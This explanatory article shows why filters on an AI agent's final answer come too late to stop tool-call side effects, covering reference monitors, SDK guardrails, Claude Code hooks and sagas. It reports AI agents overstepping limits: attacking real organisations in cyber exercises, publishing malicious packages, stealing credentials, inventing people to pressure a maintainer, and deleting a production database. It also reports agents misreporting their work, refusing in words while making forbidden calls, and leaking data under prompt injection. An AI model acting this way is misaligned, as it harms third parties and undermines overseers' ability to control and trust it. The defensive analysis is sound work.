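During one exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install most Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. One belonged to a security company. The package sent the company's credentials back to the model, which used them to get into the company's database. Removing the package prevented further installations, but it couldn't undo the earlier ones or the theft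 of the credentials.

In another exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. The model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

Anthropic established these facts from its own transcripts, with Irregular's help. It reached two of the three affected organisations before publishing, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The earliest of the three incidents happened in April, so about three months passed before anyone found it. Anthropic later found a fourth, from January, in a set of transcripts that its first search had missed. It has since given METR, which evaluates AI models, access for an independent investigation.

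Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it attributed the attacks mainly to the models' false belief that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. In the later assessment, it concedes that it relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript, with clearer signs that the targets were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its behaviour barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous, whereas an honest mistake would have been easier to correct.

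AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during a cyber exercise that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. The actions occurred in 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July 2026. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to test the limits of what the models could do.

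In the worst sequence, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The agent also sent messages and files to real people to persuade them to run harmful code. A human reviewer recognised the malicious code and rejected it. AISI found no resulting real-world harm and worked with GitHub, which hosts the project, to remove what the agent had left there. But the messages had already reached their recipients, so AISI could only notify them.

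AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and shut down the runs within an hour. It then arrived at the count by combining automated scans of the transcripts with manual review. The institute admits that it configured some tasks wrongly, so that they appeared to the agent to have no solution within the rules. In other runs, agents acted outside the rules even though they had what they needed to solve the exercise as intended.

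### Why these cases don't give a rate

AISI's case is one of the few where the total number of runs is known. Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). The other five models had no incidents in a combined 44 runs. The 21% is close to the 19.2% from the simulated tasks only by coincidence. The simulated tasks were everyday chores, while AISI asked agents to attack a network with their usual safeguards off.

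Anthropic's numbers are harder still to turn into a rate. In July, it reported six runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. After discovering the fourth incident, it widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious. Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million. Nearly all of the difference comes from which transcripts were searched, since many recorded work with little opportunity to attack anyone.

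For ordinary businesses, there is usually no denominator from which to calculate a rate. The incident with Yue's inbox became news because she works on AI safety and wrote about it. A shop that discovers three wrong refunds will probably correct them and tell nobody, and another may never notice. Published incidents show that agents can exceed what they were allowed to do, with real consequences, but counting them doesn't show how often this happens.

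### From one call to a whole task

A rate per call can also look much safer than the same rate over a long task. As an illustration, suppose that an agent gets one call in 1,000 wrong, that a task takes 200 calls, and that each call is independent of the others. The chance that a task contains at least one wrong call is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^200 = 1 − 0.999^200 ≈ 0.18

or about 18%. The complaint about the broken mug took three calls, for which the chance is only 0.3%. To bring the 200-call task down to 1%, the agent would have to get no more than about one call in 20,000 wrong.

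The one-in-1,000 rate is invented, and errors in different calls are probably not independent. An agent reads the results of its earlier calls before it writes the next one, so if it looks up the wrong order first, it may then refund that order and email the customer who placed it.

Anthropic's later experiments on the AISI case suggest how strong this effect can be. Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic replayed the run in which Mythos 5 targeted the open-source project. The model began the attack in 83% of replays, but in only 13% when researchers inserted a remark about the risk to real people into its earlier reasoning. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when it was given further information that the developers were real people. Newer models began the attack in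 0% to 13% of replays.

If wrong calls cluster like this, the 18% overstates the share of tasks affected and is misleading about the damage. Suppose 1,000 tasks make 200 calls each, and 200 of all those calls are wrong. If the errors are independent, about 181 tasks contain at least one, and hardly any contain more than two. If the errors come in bursts of 20, only ten tasks are affected, with 20 wrong calls in each. A shop may prefer ten bad tasks to 181, unless the wrong calls in one of the ten are payments.

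The chance of an error may also rise as a task gets longer, as the example of Yue's inbox suggests. If so, a rate from short tests would underestimate the risk in long ones. Separate runs are also not always independent. In AISI's exercise, one agent left public messages with instructions for reusing the accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them.

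## Why does a filter on the model's answer come too late?

A filter on a model's final answer is a program that reads the text and blocks it if something is wrong. An agent writes its final answer after its last tool call, so the filter can't prevent actions the agent has already taken. Filtering the answer is sensible for a chatbot without tools, because it can't do anything except answer.

### A refund, second by second

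A customer tells the shop's agent that the coffee pot she bought for 50 euros arrived broken. The order details are already in the conversation. The model writes a refund of 500 euros instead of 50. The clock times below are fictional, but the order of events would be the same in any harness that runs calls as soon as the model writes them.

| Time | Event | Paid out so far |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:00 | The customer asks for her money back | 0 euros |
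| 14:02:03 | The model writes a call to `issue_refund` with the amount 500 | 0 euros |
| 14:02:04 | The harness runs the function, which contacts the payment provider | 0 euros |
| 14:02:05 | The payment provider accepts the refund (the commit point) | 500 euros |
| 14:02:06 | The harness adds the provider's confirmation to the conversation | 500 euros |
| 14:02:09 | The model writes its answer, which mentions a refund of 500 euros | 500 euros |
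| 14:02:10 | The filter blocks the answer | 500 euros |
| 14:02:11 | The customer sees an error message | 500 euros |

The filter compares the answer with the order, correctly finds that the amount is ten times too high, and blocks the answer within a second. The shop is still 450 euros short, because the money went out five seconds earlier.

A faster filter wouldn't help, because the model writes its answer only after reading the provider's confirmation that the refund has gone through. Even an instant filter would be four seconds late. A check can still stop the refund between 14:02:03 and 14:02:05, when the number 500 already exists as text but the money is still in the shop's account, provided the harness waits for the result.

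### How blocking the answer can make things worse

The error message tells the customer that something went wrong and that she should try again. As far as she knows, she hasn't had a refund, so she repeats her request. If the confirmation of the first refund is still in the conversation, the model may reply that the money is on its way. But if the error ended the run and the application starts a new one, the new conversation mentions a broken coffee pot but no refund, so the model calls `issue_refund` again. The shop has then paid 550 euros for a 50-euro pot if the model gets the amount right this time, or 1,000 euros if it repeats the mistake.

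Without the filter, the customer would have read that she was getting 500 euros, and an honest customer might have pointed out the error. Unless the filter also alerts the shop, the error may go unnoticed until the end of the month.

The payment tool can prevent the second payment if it recognises repeats. The usual method is an idempotency key, a label that the harness attaches to each request. The provider pays at most once for each label. The developer has to choose the label carefully:

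- If the label is the identifier of the tool call, the second call has a new identifier and goes through.
- If the label combines the order number and the amount, refunds of 500 and 50 euros count as different requests, and both go through.
- If the label is the order number alone, the provider refuses the second payment. It will also refuse a legitimate one when a teapot from the same order turns out to be cracked.

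None of these labels brings back the first 500 euros.

### The timing rule

A check can prevent a side effect only if it finishes before the commit point, whether the check is a line of code, a second model or a person.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, a paper on a system that holds an agent's effects back until it has checked them, provide a notation for this. In their notation, commit(*s*, *t*) means that the side effect *s* reaches its commit point at time *t*, after which the system can't undo it automatically. The constraints at that time are

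C_t = (I_t, A_t, P_t)

where I_t is what the user currently wants, A_t is the authority that the agent has, and P_t is the system's policy. A run violates these constraints if

∃ s, t: commit(s, t) ∧ ¬Allowed(s, C_t)

In words, a side effect *s* commits at some time *t*, although the constraints at *t* don't allow it. In the coffee pot example, *s* is the refund of 500 euros and *t* is 14:02:05. The refund is more than the customer asked for, and it breaks any sensible refund policy.

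The formula doesn't depend on anything that happens after *t*, so once a run has satisfied it, no later event can change that, including blocking the answer. If the customer returns the extra 450 euros, the shop recovers its loss, but the agent still made a payment it wasn't allowed to make.

Let *v* be the time at which a check's verdict reaches the software that could stop *s*. The check can prevent *s* only if *v* < *t*. For the filter, *v* = 14:02:10 and *t* = 14:02:05, so it cannot prevent *s*. Even when the verdict arrives in time, it also has to be right, and the software has to act on it.

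The developer can change *t* as well as *v*. Suppose the shop puts refunds in a queue and sends them to the payment provider at 14:15. The same filter now reaches its verdict almost 13 minutes before that. But it prevents the refund only if its verdict also removes the refund from the queue. If it just replaces the answer with an error message, the refund still goes out at 14:15.

A check can also come too early. Suppose a large refund needs the owner's approval, and she gives it on Monday. On Tuesday the customer writes that she has found the missing lid and wants to keep the pot. On Wednesday the harness resumes the run and issues the refund. The owner was right to approve it on Monday, but the formula uses the constraints that hold when the action is committed, and by Wednesday the customer no longer wanted a refund.

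Chen and colleagues sort existing defences into five stages, from checks before the model has planned anything to recovery and audit after the effect. They point out that later defences can draw on more evidence of what the agent did, but may come too late to prevent an irreversible effect. The best time to check is therefore often just before the commit point, when most of the evidence is available and the effect can still be prevented.

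The final answer is also a side effect, and its commit point is when the customer sees it. The filter blocks the answer at 14:02:10, a second before the customer would have read it. If the answer had contained another customer's address, the filter would have prevented a leak, which is a good reason to have one.

### The reference monitor

More than fifty years ago, security engineers settled on checking each access before allowing it. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers, and the main danger was a malicious user who had a legitimate account and could write programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the Air Force, recommended a reference monitor, which compares each access that a program proposes with a list of the accesses its user may have and allows only those on the list. A pre-call check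 in an agent likewise runs after the model proposes a tool call and before the call is executed.

Anderson requires that the mechanism be tamper-proof, that every access pass through it, and that it be small enough to analyze and test completely.

A filter on the answer fails the second requirement as a defence against wrong refunds, because the refund never passes through it. Anderson found a similar gap in the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but it suspended this check while the operating system acted on the program's behalf. The operating system as a whole could not be relied on as the check either, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely.

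Pre-call checks can fail these requirements too. A line of code that refuses refunds above 50 euros is easy to test, but a guard model with billions of parameters isn't, because tests can reveal some of its failures without showing that there are no others. Anderson made the same point about "tiger teams", which tested systems by trying to break into them. He wrote that if a team found no way in, the system's security was still unknown.

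The list of permitted accesses also has to be detailed enough. A monitor that checks only whether the agent may use `issue_refund` would let the 500-euro refund through, because the agent is allowed to use that tool, so the monitor also needs a rule about the amount.

### Which policies a monitor can enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out exactly which policies a monitor can enforce by watching a program run. He treats a run as a sequence of events, called a trace. The monitor gets control at every relevant event and stops the program if the event would break the policy. According to the slides *Science of Security Historical Perspective*, the monitor must base a rejection solely on the prefix, the part of the trace up to that point.

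Schneider showed that these monitors can enforce only safety properties. Roughly, as Basin et al. (2012) summarize it, a safety property requires that nothing bad happens on any prefix of an acceptable trace. Once a prefix is bad, no continuation can make the whole trace acceptable.

"Never refund more than the customer paid" is a safety property. The trace for the coffee pot begins with a complaint and a refund of 500 euros. Those two events already break the policy, and blocking the answer as the third event can't undo the violation. A monitor enforces the policy by stopping the run before the refund becomes part of the trace.

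Even a monitor that checks every call in time cannot enforce some other policies. Suppose the shop wants every customer who gets a refund to send the broken item back eventually. There is no violation when the agent proposes the refund, and there is still none a week later, because the parcel might arrive tomorrow. No prefix ever shows that the customer has broken the rule, so the monitor never has grounds to step in. The shop can adopt a stricter rule and pay no refund until the item has arrived. This is a safety property that a pre-call check can enforce, though honest customers will have to wait longer for their money.

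Schneider's result alone doesn't rule out the answer filter, since the policy on refunds is a safety property. But the filter has no control over the refund. Basin et al. distinguished actions that a monitor can suppress or insert from actions that it can only observe, and *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2015) generalises this distinction to a range of levels of control. A filter on the final answer can suppress the answer, but at best it can observe the refund, by reading the provider's confirmation. It can therefore enforce "never show a customer somebody else's address", but not "never refund too much".

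### The order of checks in OpenAI's kit

The same rule explains some otherwise confusing behaviour in commercial products. OpenAI calls the checks in its Agents SDK, a kit for building agents, "guardrails". An output guardrail, which is the filter in the example, runs the developer's check on the agent's final output and, if the check fails, throws an error that halts the run. By then the agent has made its last tool call, so the error can only stop the answer.

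An input guardrail can also act too late, even though it checks the customer's message rather than the model's answer. By default, the SDK starts the guardrail and the agent at the same time. Suppose a customer falsely claims that the manager has approved a 500-euro refund, and the guardrail is a second model that needs six seconds to detect the lie. If the agent commits the payment after five seconds, the guardrail raises the alarm one second too late. OpenAI warns that in this mode the model may already have run tools when a guardrail triggers.

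To avoid this, the developer can set the option `runInParallel` to false, so that the model doesn't start until the guardrail has finished. The customer then waits six seconds longer. OpenAI suggests the parallel mode where lower latency matters more than "avoiding speculative work". In a chatbot, that work is a few sentences that the application throws away, but the shop's agent can make a payment before the guardrail has finished.

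The SDK also has tool guardrails, which run on every call to the function they belong to. A guardrail that runs before the function can skip the call and send the model a message instead, or end the whole run. Schneider's monitors can only end the run, whereas skipping one call lets the agent continue its other work.

A guardrail that runs after the function can replace the result or end the run, but the function has already run. In OpenAI's example, if a tool's result contains a secret key, the model receives the message "Output contained sensitive data" instead. If the shop put such a guardrail on `issue_refund` and it rejected the provider's confirmation, the model might call the function again as if the refund had failed, and the shop could refund the customer twice for one request.

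A separate OpenAI library, also called Guardrails, checks for prompt injection before and after each tool call, according to OpenAI. It applies its other checks, such as those for personal data, only to the agent's input and output.

Consistent with the timing rule, OpenAI tells developers who need a check around every custom tool call to "Put validation next to the tool that creates the side effect." For agents that carry out authorised security tests, it recommends evaluating each sensitive call before it executes. It also says the check should fail closed, meaning the call doesn't run if the review times out or becomes unavailable.

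### Hooks before and after a tool in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets developers attach scripts called hooks to fixed points in the loop. A hook signals an objection by exiting with code 2. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* lists the effect of that exit code at each point, including these five.

| Hook event | When the hook runs | Effect of an objection |
|---|---|---|
| `PreToolUse` | Before a tool runs | The tool doesn't run |
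| `PostToolUse` | After a tool has succeeded | The model reads the hook's message |
| `PostToolBatch` | After a group of parallel calls, before the model's next turn | The loop stops |
| `Stop` | When the model has finished responding | The model has to continue |
| `MessageDisplay` | While the model's text appears on the screen | None, and the original text appears |

In the row for `PostToolUse`, Anthropic gives the reason in four words: "the tool already ran".

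One of Anthropic's example scripts searches a proposed command for `rm -rf`, which deletes a directory and everything in it. Suppose the model wants to run `rm -rf /tmp/build`. Claude Code first runs the script as a `PreToolUse` hook. The script finds the forbidden text and denies the call, so the directory isn't deleted, and Claude Code sends the model the reason. If a developer attached a similar script to `PostToolUse` by mistake, it would find the same text, but the model would receive the objection only after the command had deleted the directory.

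Objecting after a tool call has run can still limit further damage. If the first of ten refunds is wrong, a `PostToolBatch` hook can stop the loop before the model requests the other nine, unless it requested all ten at once. Objecting in a `Stop` hook is riskier because it sends the model back to work. The model might then report the wrong refund, or it might call more tools.

The word "block" can mislead developers. In an earlier version of the documentation, Anthropic wrote that `PostToolUse` hooks "can control whether a tool call proceeds". But the option it called "block" only sent the model a reason, and Anthropic noted elsewhere on the same page that the tool had already run.

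Even a hook that starts before the tool runs can return its decision too late. If an ordinary `PreToolUse` script reaches its time limit, Claude Code cancels it and by default lets the call continue to the usual permission checks. Anthropic warns developers not to rely on a stalled hook to block a call. A hook may also exit after handing the decision to a background process. If that process denies the call after Claude Code has stopped reading the hook's output, the denial has no effect.

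A mistyped file name can disable a check in the same way. If the script doesn't exist, Claude Code reports an error and by default goes ahead with the call. It does the same if the script crashes with exit code 1, the conventional sign of failure on Unix systems, without having printed a valid decision. In recent versions, developers can set `onFailure` to `"block"` so that a missing, crashed or timed-out hook stops the call. This is OpenAI's "fail closed", offered as an option rather than the default. Going ahead after a failure is convenient when the script merely tidies up code, but a failed check on the shop's payments should stop the call.

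Anderson's demand that nobody can tamper with the check also applies to hooks. Claude Code reads hooks from settings files and normally picks up changes automatically, so an agent that edited such a file could switch off its own checks. Administrators can instead put hooks in centrally managed settings, where user or project settings can't disable them.

### Isn't a tool call an output too?

OWASP counts a tool call as output. Under that definition, a filter on the model's output can stop the refund.

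A filter can prevent an unintended action if it reads the call and the harness waits for its verdict. At 14:02:03 the request for 500 euros is still only text, so a filter that compares it with the order can reject it. The shop then keeps its money, and the customer keeps her claim to 50 euros. Such a filter is a pre-call check, even if its supplier calls it something else. The timing rule excludes only verdicts that arrive after the commit point.

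The ambiguity can still mislead a developer who buys a product that promises output filtering. The product might inspect every tool call or only the final answer. To find out, the developer can give the agent a harmless tool that writes a line to a log, then have the agent call it in a way the filter should block. If the line appears in the log, the filter didn't stop the call in time.

If a tool runs on Anthropic's servers, a filter in the developer's application usually receives the call only after the tool has finished running, so even inspecting everything that reaches the application may not prevent an unintended action. The check has to run where the tool runs, or the developer has to leave the tool out.

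A developer can also have the filter check an answer before the model calls the tool. The shop could have the agent announce each refund and wait for the customer to confirm it. At 14:02:03 the model would write that it is about to refund 500 euros, and the filter would block that message before the model wrote a call. This works only if the harness later refuses any amount other than the one the filter approved. Otherwise the model can announce 50 euros, get the customer's confirmation, and then write a call for 500.

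## What would an output filter miss even if it ran in time?

Suppose the shop holds every refund in a queue until 14:15, so the filter on the agent's answer finishes before any money moves. The model again writes a call for 500 euros instead of 50, but this time its answer is just "Your refund is on its way." The filter passes that answer, and at 14:15 the shop pays out 500 euros. The filter ran before the commit point but missed the error because it checked only the answer, and the wrong amount appeared only in the tool call.

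### Refusing in words while making the call

A model's answer can even contradict its tool call. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models simulated tools in six fields, including pharmaceuticals, finance and law, and asked them for data they weren't allowed to fetch. Five of the seven forbidden requests in each field used a jailbreak, a trick for getting around a model's safety training, such as asking it to play a character who ignores the rules. They also varied the model's standing instructions and whether the request named a tool. They collected 17,420 usable runs, of which 3,887 used legitimate requests for comparison.

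They score each run *x* as follows:

GAP(*x*) = T-safe(*x*) ∧ ¬TC-safe(*x*)

A run is T-safe if the final answer contains a refusal and none of the personal data that the researchers planted. It is TC-safe if the model attempted no forbidden call. A run is a GAP case if the model refuses in its answer but attempted a forbidden call anyway.

The table covers the forbidden requests under neutral instructions. The last three columns break down the runs with a forbidden call by what the answer contained, and the final column is the remainder after subtracting the other two.

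| Model | Forbidden call | Answer had personal data | Answer refused | Answer did neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20% | 11% | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69% | 46% | 21% | 2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67% | 48% | 4% | 15% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79% | 42% | 4% | 33% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70% | 46% | 8% | 16% |
| GLM-4.7 | 77% | 57% | 7% | 13% |

A filter that searches answers for personal data could at best catch the runs whose answers contained some. With DeepSeek V3.2, it would miss nearly half of the runs with a forbidden call. This share probably overstates the problem a little, because in a third of the runs other software removed personal data from the tools' results before the model could repeat it.

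A refusal is also poor evidence that the model attempted nothing forbidden. When the instructions encouraged GPT-5.2 to use its tools, it refused in 266 runs but had attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them (79%). The rate was 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and between 34% and 53% for the other four models. Telling the models to verify authorisation before every call helped, but 219 GAP cases remained, spread across all six models.

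These models weren't necessarily being deceptive. A model may have fetched the records, then identified them as confidential and withheld them. Withholding the output helps when the tool only reads data, but it wouldn't reverse a call to `issue_refund`, because the customer would already have the money.

In some other runs, GPT-5.2 wrote "[REDACTED]" in its answer in place of a social security number or a date of birth, while its tool call contained the real value. Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that safety training mostly rewards good text and carries over only partly to the choice of tool calls. They present this as a hypothesis because their experiment measured only behaviour, not what happens inside a model.

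### What agents leave out of their reports

Agents also give misleading accounts of ordinary work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. In 59% to 96% of the incomplete runs, depending on the model, the agent either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap.

Some false reports follow a lot of genuine work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged a set of changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to the wrong place and reported "Done." The code never reached the proposal that the user wanted to update, but an output filter could not determine that from the word "Done." Overstated success accounted for 235 of the unfaithful claims in the paper, or 69.3%.

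Agents can often supply information that their reports leave out. According to *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026), agents correctly supplied 93.6% of the tested facts about the state of their work when asked, but their reports contained enough information to recover only 52.0%. A supervisor could ask more questions, but can't be expected to think of every failure or workaround worth asking about.

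Consulting the harness's own record is safer. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) concludes that a model's progress report is useful for diagnosis but unsafe to rely on alone when trusted software has recorded the same events. The shop's harness has a record of the call for 500 euros, whatever the model tells the customer.

### Data that leaves inside a request

An answer can be accurate even when a tool call has sent private data to a stranger, as when the shop's agent puts a customer's name and street into the address of a page it fetches.

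Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, tested this with an agent that could search the web and read a fictional company's internal documents. They hid instructions in a web page telling the agent to send them a secret from those documents, then asked it to summarise the page. They tried 1,068 versions of the attack on each of 28 models, with no defences beyond the models' own training.

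The success rate ranged from 0% for six models to 72.4% for xAI's Grok 4. The second-highest rate was 29.1%, and 15 of the models sent the secret in fewer than 2% of attempts. The researchers found no clear relationship between a model's size and its vulnerability, and attribute the differences mainly to the developers' safeguards. The low rates are encouraging, but the researchers tried each version only once per model, while attackers can try repeatedly.

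Rall and colleagues measured whether the secret reached their server. In *Silent Egress* (2026), Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay also examined the agent's final answers. They ran a similar attack 480 times on an agent built on Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model. Data leaked in 423 runs (88%), and the final answer looked harmless in 95% of those, so a filter on the answer would have missed about 400 leaks. In 120 control runs with ordinary web pages, the agent never contacted the attacker's server.

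The 88% would probably be much lower for a well-protected commercial agent. Lan and colleagues made the attack easier by putting the secret directly in the model's context and giving the model only minimal instructions. The 95% matters more for an output filter because it concerns what the answer reveals after an attack has worked.

Agents also send tools more data than a task requires. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on fictional work in healthcare, finance, law and business. In a sample of 100 scenarios per model, the agents passed unnecessary sensitive data to external tools 62% to 86% of the time. These models are older, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

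### Summaries and re-encoded data

When private data does reach the answer, a filter can still fail to recognise it. Simple content filters look for exact strings, such as a customer's address, or for patterns, such as the digits of a payment card. If a patient's record contains a diagnosis code and the agent writes that the patient "is being treated for diabetes", the answer reveals the diagnosis without repeating the code.

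El Yagoubi and colleagues compared several ways of detecting leaks in 1,000 excerpts from agents' runs:

| Method | Leaks found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Search for planted marker strings | 8% | 0% |
| The same search, plus patterns for structured data | 18% | 0.2% |
| A language model as judge | 93% | 6.2% |
| All three together | 93% | 4.8% |

The 8% figure slightly understates what literal matching can catch, because the search looked only for markers the researchers had planted. A filter with access to the shop's customer database could also look for real names and addresses. But it would still miss most paraphrases, and 82% of the leaks the researchers detected could be found only by the language model.

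The language model's false alarms would also be a nuisance. If the shop's agent gives 1,000 harmless answers a day and the same rate applies, the combined method would wrongly flag 48 of them.

Someone can get data past a filter by re-encoding it. A phone number spelled out in words no longer matches a pattern for digits, but the recipient can easily turn it back into a number. El Yagoubi and colleagues list such encoding tricks among their attacks but don't report a separate success rate for them.

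### Which agents and tools a check covers

A developer may also put a good check where it doesn't run. In OpenAI's kit for building agents, output guardrails run only for the agent that produces the final output. Suppose the shop has one agent that issues refunds and then hands the conversation to a second agent, which writes to the customer. An output guardrail attached only to the refund agent would never run.

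Tool guardrails run only on the function tools the developer has attached them to, so a guardrail on `issue_refund` doesn't check `send_email`. OpenAI also notes that its hosted tools and built-in tools, such as the one for running shell commands, don't use these guardrails. So a developer who adds a tool has to find out which checks apply to it.

In AgentLeak, a filter that removes sensitive data from the final answer cut leaks there from 48% of runs to 1%, but leaks in the messages between agents and in their shared memory stayed at 31% because the filter processed neither. El Yagoubi and colleagues count any unnecessary sharing between agents as a leak, even if no outsider reads the messages. A shop that runs both agents on its own computers may reasonably worry less about such sharing than about leaks in a customer's chat.

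Moving the check closer to the action helps. *AgentPrivArena* (2026) describes a check on what agents are about to write to other services, such as a message to a third party. Across 389 tasks, it reduced the share of tasks with a leak from 46.8% to 17.8%. Most of the leaks it missed involved information that never reached the part of the system that makes the decision. Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari (2026), whose *guardscope* framework measures the coverage of such controls, note more generally that a control can check only the actions that pass through the point where it is placed.

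### What output control is good for

The 98% reduction in leaks in AgentLeak's final answers is a good result if the aim is to keep private text from the reader. Output control can also keep an agent to its job. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the transport company Uber uses to check both customers' requests and agents' answers against descriptions of what each agent is for. On the researchers' own benchmark, it classified 95.9% of cases correctly, compared with 85.7% for a generic check by a language model, and the rate of false approvals fell from 25.0% to 4.7%. The researchers acknowledge that the guardrails they evaluated "do not inspect intermediate actions", so these figures don't show whether an agent has made a wrong refund.

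Output control can also prevent an act when another program would run the model's text. OWASP calls this risk improper output handling. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre gives the example of a shop's chatbot whose answer contains a script. If the shop's website inserts the answer into a page unchanged, the customer's browser may run the script. Encoding the answer first makes the browser show the script as text instead of running it. A check can also reject a database query that the model has written, if the check runs before the database executes the query.

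A check on a tool's result runs too late to stop that tool call, but it may prevent the next one. In the example of the courier's page with white text, the request for the page has already gone out when the check runs. But if a guardrail detects the hidden instruction and replaces the result with an error message, the instruction never reaches the model and so cannot lead it to write the call to `send_email`.

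Cartagena and Teixeira provide some evidence that withholding results helps. In one version of their experiment, software blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from tool results. Under neutral instructions, the share of runs in which a forbidden call led to personal data in the answer fell by 6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 31 for GLM-4.7. Because the software did both at once, the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from withholding results.

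Finally, an output filter can raise an alarm. If the filter in the coffee pot example alerts an employee and suspends the agent's access to `issue_refund`, the shop can start trying to recover the 450 euros immediately, and the agent can't refund the next customer ten times too much. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre recommends logging prompts, outputs and tool calls for investigating incidents like this. The employee especially needs the record of the tool call, because the model's answer may not mention the amount.

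## Can an executed action be undone?

After the agent has refunded 500 euros for a 50-euro coffee pot, the shop can ask the customer to return 450 euros. She may agree, or she may already have spent the money. If the agent had overwritten the pot's description on the website, an employee could restore the old text in a minute. If it had emailed the customer's address to a stranger, the shop could do little except apologise.

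### What recovery can achieve

A rollback restores the state from before the action. It works best for data that the shop controls and keeps copies of. If the product descriptions are in files under version control, a system that stores every past version of a file, the employee can select yesterday's version and get back exactly the same text.

Compensation is a new action that makes up for an earlier one. The shop can't roll back the refund, because the money is in the customer's account. It can only arrange a second payment in the opposite direction. If that works, the shop gets its 450 euros back, but somebody had to persuade the customer to pay, and her statement shows both payments.

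Some actions can't be undone. If an agent sends a customer's address to a stranger, the shop can't make the stranger forget it once he has read it. The shop may still be able to limit the consequences. If the agent leaks a password, the shop can change it, which makes the old one useless but doesn't reverse anything a thief has already done with it. A home address is harder to change, and a medical diagnosis can't be changed at all.

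Recovery often gets harder as time passes. Suppose the agent mistakenly lowers the price of the coffee pot to 5 euros. If an employee notices at once, restoring the file solves the problem. If twelve customers have already ordered, the shop also has to cancel their orders or sell twelve pots at a loss.

### Sagas

Database researchers studied compensation in the 1980s because relying on rollback for long tasks would block other users for too long. To keep a group of changes provisional, a database usually locks the records involved until the program commits. This causes little trouble if the program takes a fraction of a second, but *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) considers transactions that last for hours or days. In one of its examples, a program reserves seats on several flights and waits for the customer's input after each reservation. If the program kept its locks until the end,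 nobody else could book those flights while it ran.

They proposed splitting such a task, which they called a saga, into smaller transactions T_1, T_2, …, T_n. Each one commits as soon as it finishes and releases its locks. For each T_i, the programmer also supplies a compensating transaction C_i. The system then guarantees that one of two sequences will run. The preferred one is

T_1, T_2, …, T_n

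and the other, for some *j* with 0 ≤ *j* < *n*, is

T_1, T_2, …, T_j, C_j, …, C_2, C_1

If the customer wants five seats and the task fails after the third, the system cancels the third, the second and the first, in that order.

Garcia-Molina and Salem stress that compensation doesn't necessarily return the database to its old state. Suppose a flight has 40 reservations when the program adds one, and two other people then book seats, which makes 43. The compensating transaction has to subtract one, which gives 42. If it wrote back the old number, 40, the airline would lose track of two passengers. Other people can also see the results of a saga before it has finished, so somebody may find the flight full because of a reservation that the system cancels an hour later.

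A developer can apply the same scheme to an agent's tools. To replace a broken mug, a shop's agent might reserve a new mug, create a shipping order and email the customer. The agent can compensate for the first two steps by cancelling the reservation and the shipping order. It can't undo an email the customer has read, only send a correction. In the 1987 scheme, the last transaction in a saga needs no compensating step, because no later step can fail. The shop should therefore have the agent send the email last. If the agent sent it first and the mug was out of stock, the shop would have promised a replacement it couldn't deliver.

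Sagas were a remedy for tasks that stop halfway, but the 500-euro refund succeeded, so no failure triggered a compensating transaction. To recover the money, somebody first has to notice that the amount was wrong, and the customer must still be able and willing to pay it back.

### The deletion at PocketOS

Recovery can depend heavily on the service that carries out a call, as a case from April 2026 shows. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, which held its customers' live data, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

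The first published account was *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane. According to Crane, PocketOS was using Cursor, a programming tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it found that a credential didn't match. To fix this, it set out to delete a volume, a block of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It needed a token, a key that identifies a program to Railway's systems, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove domain names.

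The agent then sent Railway a single request, a call to `volumeDelete` with the volume's identifier. Railway's system didn't require confirmation. Crane says it took nine seconds.

When he asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only the test environment. It also listed the rules it had broken, including one against running destructive commands the user hadn't requested. As with the agent that deleted Yue's emails, an explanation written afterwards doesn't establish the cause. But the rule was evidently in the agent's instructions, and it didn't prevent the call.

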